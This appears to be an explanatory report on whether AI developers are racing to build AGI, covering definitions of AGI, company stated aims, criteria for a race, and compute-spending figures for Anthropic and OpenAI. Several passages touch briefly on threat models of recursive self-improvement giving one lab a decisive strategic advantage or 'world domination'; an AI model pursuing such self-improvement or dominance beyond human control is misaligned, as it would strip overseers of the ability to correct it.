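# Is there a race to build AGI, and how much research at the leading AI companies goes to general systems?

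## What counts as general research, and what counts as a race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. For decades the field mostly produced programs that did one thing very well, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a clear trend since then towards systems that handle many kinds of task. This trend led to the chatbots of the 2020s, in which a single model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about medicine.

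A handful of companies lead this work. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. These companies earn money from subscriptions, tools for programmers and, at Google and Meta, advertising. Several of their leaders also say they expect to build AGI soon. Politicians often describe this work as a race, and the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan.

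The remaining questions are how much of the companies' money, computing power and staff goes to general systems, and whether the competition between them is a race in any strict sense. Both answers depend on definitions. For example, a different definition can change whether a large part of a company's budget counts as general research.

### What the terms mean

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

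OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and this definition carries the most commercial weight. It is based on what a system can do in the labour market, but it doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by jobs, hours or wages. *Our principles*, a later statement by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), keeps AGI as the company's mission without restating the definition.

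In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI in cognitive rather than economic terms, as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard psychological model of human cognition and weighted each at 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

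A company could announce AGI by one definition while its system remained well short of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised economic know-how, so an AI with every ability of an educated adult might still lack the training to do most paid jobs. An AI might also outperform people at most paid work and still lose marks for poor hearing or a weak memory.

Critics go further and doubt that the term AGI is usable at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the educated-adult standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev objects that such a poorly defined goal gives nobody a roadmap or a reliable way to tell when it has been reached. These are serious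 objections to any claim that AGI is near or already here. They matter less to the question of where research money goes, because an observer can tell whether a company is building broad or specialised systems without deciding which broad system would count as AGI.

A *general-purpose model* is one that a developer trains for a wide range of tasks, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for such models gives an indicative test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions, because a model above the threshold may lack "significant generality" and one below it may have it.

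A *narrow system* does one task or works in one domain. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather modelling as an example that probably falls outside the European rules. Generality is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels, the highest covering the whole range of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that they criticised an earlier scheme for offering only "narrow" and "general". Their criticism is right for systems, but company accounts seldom allow even a two-way split, so this report has to use the cruder division for spending.

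A *frontier developer* trains models at or near the highest capability of their time. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, applies the term to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. It calls a frontier developer "large" if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A fixed number is easy to check, but it goes out of date and can miss a company that reaches high capability with less computing power. To keep the definitions current, the legislature told a state agency to review them every year from 2027.

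### How a company makes and sells a model

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that all three developers they examined spent most of their R&D compute budget on work other than the final training runs that produce released models. The three were OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

The work starts with experiments, in which researchers train models at various scales to see which ideas hold up, generate synthetic data (training material that other models produce), and train some models that the company never releases. The final training run then produces the released version. Denain and Wu include two phases in this run. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of general data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and strengthens particular skills such as coding. After that, the company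 runs the finished model, which engineers call inference, and charges customers for the answers.

Spending on training and inference does not divide neatly into research and business, because research also uses inference, which means running a model. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts, consists largely of running the model. So does generating synthetic data. Staff also use finished models in their own research, and a chip does the same work whether it serves an engineer inside the company or a paying customer.

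### Two distinctions that people often confuse

A system is general or narrow depending on how wide a range of tasks it can do. Spending counts as research if it goes towards developing a system, and as product spending if it goes towards delivering one to customers. Because these distinctions are independent, an AI company that launches a tool for programmers has not necessarily given up AGI for commerce, and a research budget of several billion dollars may not all go towards AGI.

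| Example | General or narrow? | Research or product? |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | General | Research, though the resulting model usually goes on sale |
| Coding agent built on a general model | Narrow use, general model beneath | Product; the training that improved its coding was research |
| Video generator | Borderline: one kind of output, almost any subject | Product once on sale; research while in development |
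| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Narrow | Research |
| Advert recommender | Narrow | Product |

AlphaFold is the clearest example of narrow research. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), defines narrow as a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and lists AlphaFold as superhuman within its scope. It outperforms the best scientists at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, but it cannot write a paragraph about the result. The advert recommender, which estimates which advert a user will respond to, is just as specialised and exists to earn money today. An advertising company can spend heavily on such AI without making progress towards AGI.

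The coding agent is harder to classify, and it matters more because so much of the industry's revenue now comes from products like it. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and tries again when a test fails. To build one, a developer takes a general model, trains it further on programming, and gives it instructions, tools and permission to act on a computer. The customer buys a narrow product, but the underlying model is still general. It can translate Portuguese or summarise a contract, and the developer can later sell it to lawyers with a different set of tools.

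Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators test the whole system, including its tools, because testing the model alone is an increasingly poor guide to how the system will perform in use. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the tools around it. For tracing research money, however, it is better to look at the underlying model. The European Commission's guidelines support this approach. A company that adapts somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. After lighter specialisation, the regulator still treats it as the same general model. California's law likewise adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the computing total for the model they modify.

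If a company devotes most of its post-training to coding because programmers pay well, calling the whole effort general research is arguably too generous. But coding skill also helps the company's own researchers, who can use the agent to write the software for their next experiments. The same training serves both purposes, and only the company could say in what proportion.

Classifying video generators as general or narrow can greatly change how much of a company's training spending counts as general. Under the European test, a large text-to-video model counts as general-purpose unless it lacks significant generality. But it produces only video clips, and would fail the educated-adult standard in almost every area. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent about $18 million on the final training of one such model, Hailuo 02, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. That is roughly 40%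 of the company's spending on final training runs for its 2025 models.

### Four tests for a race

Companies compete all the time, and most of the time nobody needs the word race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, offer an explicit definition: an actor races to AGI if the aim of getting there before others is what primarily drives its decisions about AI development. They had states in mind, above all the United States and China. Their definition also rests on motive, which outsiders cannot observe. Four tests bring the idea closer to things that leave evidence:

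1. The developers share a goal.
2. They believe that being first brings an advantage that followers cannot recover.
3. They speed up in response to one another.
4. They give up something they value for the sake of speed.

These are working criteria for sorting evidence, and a competition can meet some of them and fail the rest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a shared goal because a race needs a finishing line. Countries compete over economic output, but "there is no GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. Widespread disagreement about what AGI means does not seem enough to fail this first test, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow any AI powerful enough to give its owner dominance to serve as the finishing line, whatever its label. Developers need not agree on a definition as long as each thinks its rivals are after the same prize.

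The value of winning depends on whether a lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a very demanding standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A company could have reason to race even for a smaller advantage. It might expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, to widen a lead of a few months until nobody could close it.

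Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead works this way. Progress may be so continuous that an actor would have to be many steps ahead, rather than one, to gain dominance. Rivals can also steal a model, or train their own on its answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* complicates this last point, because large laboratories also learn from small ones, especially from models that anyone can download, so imitation does not reliably favour whoever is behind. None of this settles whether developers are racing, however, because the test depends on what they *believe*, and they can race even if the prize they expect does not exist.

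Speeding up in response to one another is easier to observe but also easier to misread. Two companies that double their spending in the same year may both be reacting to eager investors or growing demand. The test requires that one developer's move be a response to another's, as when a company brings a launch forward because a competitor announced one, or cites a rival's progress in an internal memo as the reason for a new data centre.

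Safety is the usual candidate for what developers sacrifice in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat a willingness to trade some of it for competitive advantage as part of what racing involves. In its Charter, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Giving up openness about research results could also count as a sacrifice. Financial losses alone should not, since young companies routinely lose money to grow. The test is whether a developer would have kept what it gave up if it had no competitors.

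### Rivalry, patent races and arms races

Ordinary commercial rivalry can look like a race. Carmakers watch each other, hurry their launches and sometimes skimp on testing, so they meet the tests of response and sacrifice. But they have no finishing line, and a firm that loses ground this year expects a chance to regain it with the next model. AI companies could be doing the same on a larger scale. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building AGI, gives a commercial reason for their huge budgets: a company with a general system can try to sell to every sector at once, and AGI in particular could replace workers rather than assist them. The essay's claims about hidden motives need caution because it is a work of advocacy, but its point about the size of the market does not depend on them. To decide whether the companies are racing, we would need to know whether they believe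 that a company that falls behind could never catch up, because big budgets are to be expected with or without a race.

In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention, and the law gives the winner an exclusive right to it for a fixed term. The goal is definite and the other firms do lose, but they lose because of the law rather than the technology. Such races typically lead to duplicated research, and firms can run them without cutting corners on safety. No patent will give the first company to build AGI an exclusive right to it, so a company that gets there six months later can still switch on its own system, unless the first has used that time to build a lead that others can't close.

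In an arms race, each state arms because the other does, and both spend money they would rather use elsewhere. The race need not have a finishing line, since each side wants to avoid falling behind. *Keep the Future Human* applies the term to governments that fear a rival could gain an insurmountable strategic advantage by developing AGI first, but that fear describes a contest somebody can win outright. A state that has fallen behind in an ordinary arms race builds more weapons, while one that expects to lose for good has a reason to act before its rival wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of sabotage and even military strikes on data centres for this reason.

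Companies and states may also be in different contests, with firms competing for customers while their governments talk of survival. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that they did not think a race to AGI was under way, but they saw political rhetoric moving in that direction and acknowledged that some of those involved believed one had already begun.

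## Which developers say they are building AGI?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they are building AGI, and Elon Musk said the same of xAI when he launched it in 2023. Meta, Microsoft and the start-up Safe Superintelligence prefer the word *superintelligence*, which usually means AI far more capable than any person. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tells investors that its purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. A race requires a shared goal, so it matters whether these different descriptions refer to the same one.

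### What each company says it wants

DeepMind has held the aim longest, having set out in 2010 to build general AI systems, according to the history on Google DeepMind's website. The company still writes there of AI "and ultimately" AGI transforming the world. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and think it could arrive "within the coming years". A Google spokesperson, however, told Fortune (2025) that the company's safety approach could apply to more than one definition of AGI. That flexibility makes sense for safety planning, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell when Google would consider AGI achieved.

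OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider itself successful if its work helped someone else build it. The Charter defines AGI in terms of paid work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in 2024, instead describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". AI systems could meet one of these definitions years before they meet the other.

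Musk's definition of AGI is more unusual. He said in 2023 that xAI would build "a good AGI" to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He also said that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, according to DailyAI's *Musk’s mission for xAI is to find out*. Almost every human would fail that test. xAI's *Our Mission*, a later company page, gives the company's purpose as building AI that accelerates scientific discovery.

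Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Anthropic set out a formal "Company Purpose" in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, which it published in October 2026. The term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and Anthropic says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose.

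In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the company's core business plan. Many people in the industry expect to reach AGI this way, the Cyprus Mail reported in September 2026. However, a system that automated AI research would not automatically be AGI, because AI research is only one field.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring a personal version to everyone. He wrote that others in the industry instead want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He did not say how capable an assistant would have to be to count as superintelligence. In August 2026 he wrote about superintelligence again, in an essay about an agent that works for its owner around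 the clock. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, described the agent as a domestic helper that assists with sleep, weightlifting and baking cookies.

Microsoft comes closest to playing down AGI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who leads the company's AI division, rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" on the division's behalf. He wants systems that stay under human control and specialise in particular problems. His main example is medical diagnosis, and a system that could do only that would be narrow even if it were superhuman. He reports that Microsoft's system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, against about 20% for human doctors.

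But Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, and Microsoft would probably need a general-purpose model to build one. He told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted his team to focus on "the absolute frontier" of AI research (*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, 2025).

Goldman and Kahn also describe Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, as dedicated to creating superintelligence and keeping it controllable. In December 2024, Amazon announced a laboratory in San Francisco called the Amazon AGI SF Lab. In China, DeepSeek is also aiming for AGI, according to Science News.

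| Developer | Date | Stated aim | What it means by this | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | To "directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| xAI | July 2023 | "To build a good AGI" | Musk's test: it must have solved a fundamental question | Fortune; DailyAI |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | "Building AGI responsibly" | AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Dragan and colleagues |
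| Meta | July 2025 | "To bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | No threshold; an assistant that knows its user and helps with the user's own goals | Meta |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | "Humanist Superintelligence" | Very advanced AI that serves people, within limits, and tends to be specialised | Suleyman |
| Safe Superintelligence | November 2025, as reported | Superintelligence that remains controllable | In the reporters' words, AI potentially wiser than all of humanity combined | Goldman and Kahn |
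| Anthropic | October 2026 | Advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity" | Amodei's "powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Los Angeles Times; Amodei's 2024 essay |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing does not depend on what developers call their goal. By that definition, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have much the same goal, which is to build a system that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of intellectual work. xAI shares that goal if Musk's statements from 2023 still hold.

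Meta and Microsoft are harder to place. Zuckerberg differs from his rivals mainly over who should direct superintelligence and what they should use it for. He might need the same underlying system as they do, but companies offering a helpful assistant for every home would be competing for a market, with no obvious point at which one of them wins permanently. Suleyman's specialised systems would not have the same end point as AGI either, since a rival could build the world's best medical AI and still be far from building a general one. By September 2026, however, he was telling Reuters that developers were "all focused on the same aim", which he described as controlling a superintelligence, the Cyprus Mail reported.

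### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has tried to list the world's active AGI projects. Its 2017 survey found 45 of them in 30 countries, and its 2020 survey found 72 in 37 countries. The researchers used public information to look for research and development towards AGI at companies, universities and other organizations.

These surveys show that building AGI was a common aim well before ChatGPT made the subject famous. They reveal little about resources, because a university group with a handful of staff and OpenAI each count as one project. The count may have grown because new projects started or because the researchers found older ones they had missed. Even if the teams behind all 72 projects sincerely wanted to build AGI, only those with enough chips, money and skilled staff to train frontier models could take part in a race for it.

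### How the word AGI fell from favour and returned

In 2025 several companies began to talk about superintelligence instead of AGI. Meta renamed its AI operation Meta Superintelligence Labs in June, and Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had already written that the company knew how to build AGI and was starting to look beyond it. Goldman and Kahn called this rebranding "better marketing than science", because no superintelligent system existed and scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one.

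"Superintelligence" nominally set a higher target than "AGI". Suleyman explains that people often use AGI for AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence for AI that goes far beyond it. But the adjectives "personal" and "humanist" made the more extreme technology sound more domestic, and made it easier for Meta and Microsoft to call quite modest products a step towards it.

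OpenAI kept the older term, AGI, but used it less. It appears twelve times in the Charter and only twice in the longer statement of principles that Altman published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, concluded that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI and was prioritizing a broader rollout of its technology. The emphasis did change, but a word count is weak evidence that the aim changed too. Altman restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and wrote of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. The company repeated the mission in its public policy agenda that June (OpenAI, 2026).

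On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

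Marcus was right about Huang's post, which was three words long. Huang also had an interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run these models. OpenAI does define AGI, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but the best-known evidence for Astra does not test this. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people find manageable, earlier frontier models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' software around it, and 99.9% with software from OpenAI that improved its memory. This is a very large rise in six months, but learning a new game is far from meeting OpenAI's definition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the model's launch prompted talk of a "generational leap" toward AGI, a smaller claim than Brockman's slogan.

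The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang, with reservations. It judged that Astra now met "competent AGI", the first stage of a four-stage definition it had published in August 2025. Forrester accused critics of raising the definition towards superintelligence. For example, Marcus had helped write the educated-adult definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he now pointed to ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester thought went well beyond AGI.

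However, Forrester's first stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" normally means. Forrester also conceded that Astra lost what it had learned during the test when the session ended. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar weakness in earlier models.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites two earlier articles, one from 2023 and one in *Nature* from early 2026, that argued AI had already reached human-level or general intelligence. In September, by contrast, a leading developer's president said something similar while launching a product.

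No one acted as though his announcement had ended a race to AGI. Within two weeks, several chief executives were calling for slower development of still more capable systems, and other researchers were warning that AGI could arrive in as little as three years. Brockman and Huang may have made their claims too early, or the developers' real goal may be superintelligence or AI that can improve itself. A goal that keeps moving makes the competition look more like ordinary rivalry than a race, unless self-improving AI would give the first company to build it a permanent lead.

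### Whether AGI talk is marketing

Science News reports the view that AGI is little more than a marketing term. The companies have reasons to use it that way. A researcher with several job offers may choose the employer with the grandest project, and Suleyman ends his essay on the future of humanity by inviting ambitious people to apply. Investors may also pay more for a company that promises to transform the economy than for one that sells software subscriptions. Soon after Brockman's announcement, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion, according to the Cyprus Mail.

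Ambitious aims can also distract from how a company makes its money. PPC Land, a trade publication, found no mention of advertising in the 6,542 words of Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay. Meta's advertising revenue, which pays for the computing power he wrote about, had just reached $59.36 billion in one quarter.

Even a sincere aim can be a poor guide to a company's current work. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a congressional committee in the year of the Charter that much of the company's research was about advancing AI "in specific areas". One of his examples was a system for playing the video game Dota 2. He described OpenAI's goal as making sure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits humanity, and did not use the term AGI in that description.

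But companies have also written their aims into contracts. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Two large companies probably wouldn't have negotiated such a restriction if AGI were only a slogan. Still, the contract is better evidence of a wish to control powerful models than of agreement about AGI, because the cap on model size was based on computing power and didn't require a definition of general intelligence.

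OpenAI's Charter carries less weight because the company wrote it for itself, and Altman now says its operating principles may change. He promises only to be transparent about when, how and why they change.

A prospectus is stronger evidence because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. That gives a company reason to describe its plans carefully, but also to list every danger it can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes than the dramatic wording suggests.

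Anthropic devoted more of its prospectus to risks than usual. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026. Some of the difference probably comes from SpaceX's other businesses, since rockets and satellites carry more familiar risks.

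Anthropic's description of its business plan is more informative than its warnings. thezvi reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Investors could reasonably complain if Anthropic took their money on that basis without seriously intending to do so. They also could not easily force it to choose a safer goal, because the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

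A company can also use AGI as marketing and sincerely intend to build it. If it recruits people by promising to build AGI, it will end up employing many who want to build it, and some who come to fear that the company will succeed. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company. Both men had seen the work from the inside and took the goal seriously, though we can't tell from their views how Anthropic divides its budget.

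## How much do AI laboratories spend on research rather than on serving customers?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and its own use of Claude, and about a quarter on serving paying customers. These proportions are based on figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The filing is the best evidence so far of how a company whose main business is AI models divides its money. OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so outsiders know its spending mostly from leaks and press reports.

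### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) splits this into $2.38 billion (about 27%) for serving paying customers, at most about $640 million (about 7%) for free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion (about 66%) for training, research and internal use. In the first half of 2025, training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of the $2.33 billion total, or about 52%.

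Anthropic reported the total and the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two amounts by setting an upper limit on the cost of free access and attributing the rest of the bill to training, research and internal use. If free access cost less than that limit, the share for research would be higher than 66%, and with no free users it would be about 73%. It could be slightly higher still, because the cost of serving customers may include items other than computing.

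These uncertainties are probably too small to explain the rise since 2025. The share could have been 66% in both years only if Anthropic had no free users in early 2025 and nearly a quarter of its recorded cost of serving customers was for something other than computing.

Internal use is harder to separate from research. The $5.93 billion is a minimum for all the computing that served neither paying nor free users, and research is only part of that. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in the billing system, the cost goes into the same total as the cost of an experiment on a new model. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, so its internal use can't be negligible.

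A rough calculation suggests that ordinary office use is still a small part of the bill. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If each of them used $10,000 of computing a month, an invented but generous figure, six months would cost about $320 million, less than 4% of the bill. AI agents that run experiments by themselves for days could use far more, but most people would count that use as research.

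### How the accounts define research

Anthropic has three main kinds of cost, all of which include computing. *Cost of revenue* is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. *Research and development* (R&D) is mostly computing for training, research and internal use. *Sales and marketing* is largely fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) puts sales, marketing and partnership costs at $3.17 billion for the first half of 2026. The resellers' fees alone grew by $2.7 billion in a year.

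Conventional software companies also record the cost of developing their products as R&D, but they can keep selling a product for years. Anthropic has to replace its products much sooner. OnlyCFO (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1* that over 80% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions released in the previous six months. If Anthropic stopped developing models, it could lose much of its revenue within a year, so part of what it calls R&D is a cost of staying in business.

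To show how much this matters, OnlyCFO, a newsletter on company finance, counted half of Anthropic's R&D spending as a cost of serving customers. This lowered the share of revenue Anthropic kept after those costs from about 85% to 55.5%. OnlyCFO admits that the half is arbitrary. Choosing a better fraction would require knowing how much Anthropic could cut research without losing customers, which even Anthropic may not know.

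OnlyCFO's result also implies a figure for the whole R&D budget, including staff. Half of R&D equaled about 30% of $16.29 billion in revenue, so the total was about $9.7 billion. By this measure too, Anthropic spent far more on R&D (about 57% of its roughly $17 billion in total operating costs) than on serving paying customers (14%).

Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its research spending. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company. Its operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million.

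### Why the research share rose while revenue grew fourteenfold

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion a year later, yet the share of its computers used to serve customers shrank. The cost of serving customers rose about 2.3 times, while the minimum for training, research and internal use rose about five times. If serving costs had grown as fast as revenue, they would have reached about $14 billion, well above the company's total spending on computing.

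Part of the explanation is that the cost of serving customers fell sharply relative to revenue. Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid in early 2025, and 15 cents a year later. Some of this drop probably came from getting more work out of each chip, and Anthropic says such gains have continued. It says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency, and that Anthropic's margins did not fall as a result. But the cost per dollar of revenue would also fall if customers paid more for better models, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

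Anthropic was also short of computers. The company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand jumped in early 2026, it could add more capacity only by renting at short notice, which typically costs more. Tom's Hardware reasonably infers that the shortage held down serving costs, because it limited how many machines Anthropic could pay to run for customers.

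The shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic gave research so many of the machines it had. The company manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic does not disclose how it judges this. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on computing for paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue on average, and customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. The next dollar might have earned less, but Anthropic could almost certainly have sold more by moving some chips from research to customers.

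Anthropic's high research share is good evidence that it puts its next model ahead of immediate sales, but weak evidence of why it wants that model. A company that cared mainly about building AGI would put this much into research, but so might one that cared only about profit, if it planned more than a few months ahead. Anthropic's models go out of date so quickly that if it moved chips from research to serving customers, it could lose more customers next year than it gained now.

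Spending in the third quarter may have followed a different pattern. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing from July to September, more than in the previous six months combined. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the amended prospectus, which reports that $5.0 billion of compute came under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than capacity under multi-year contracts.

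Anthropic rents this extra capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved. If all of it went to customers, research could have taken no more than about half of the quarter's bill. But because research and customers share a single pool of machines, the rented ones may have let researchers keep those they already had. The higher price also means that the $5.0 billion bought less computing than it would have under a long contract, so shares of spending no longer closely match shares of machines.

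Revenue also stopped growing faster than computing costs. Revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term capacity soon.

### What outsiders know about OpenAI

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, which would put research at about 74% of the computing budget. The estimate relies on reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so spending for the last three months of that year was a projection.

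The $5 billion combines two items from these reports, because Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI distinguishes them. OpenAI spent $3 billion on what it called training compute. It also recorded $1 billion of research compute, but this was only one year's portion of a larger bill, which OpenAI amortised (spread across its accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion.

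This assumption has only a modest effect on research's share of compute. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the research bill would rise to $6 billion and its share to about 77%. If the $1 billion had been the full cost, the share would be about 69%.

Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models could make a larger difference. In 2024 Microsoft licensed these models to run in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot, and Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion leaves out the cost of running them there. It thinks this cost was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill. If the two costs were equal, research would fall to about 58% of what the two companies spent on computing for OpenAI's models. An AI company's research share can therefore look higher because a partner pays to serve some of the users.

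Epoch AI also checked the totals against other evidence. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and reportedly lost a lot of money, which is consistent with a computing bill of about $6 billion. If inference cost $1.8 billion, OpenAI would have had about half its revenue left after serving costs, which Epoch AI considers plausible. These checks partly support the overall size of the bill, but they can't confirm how OpenAI divided the research part.

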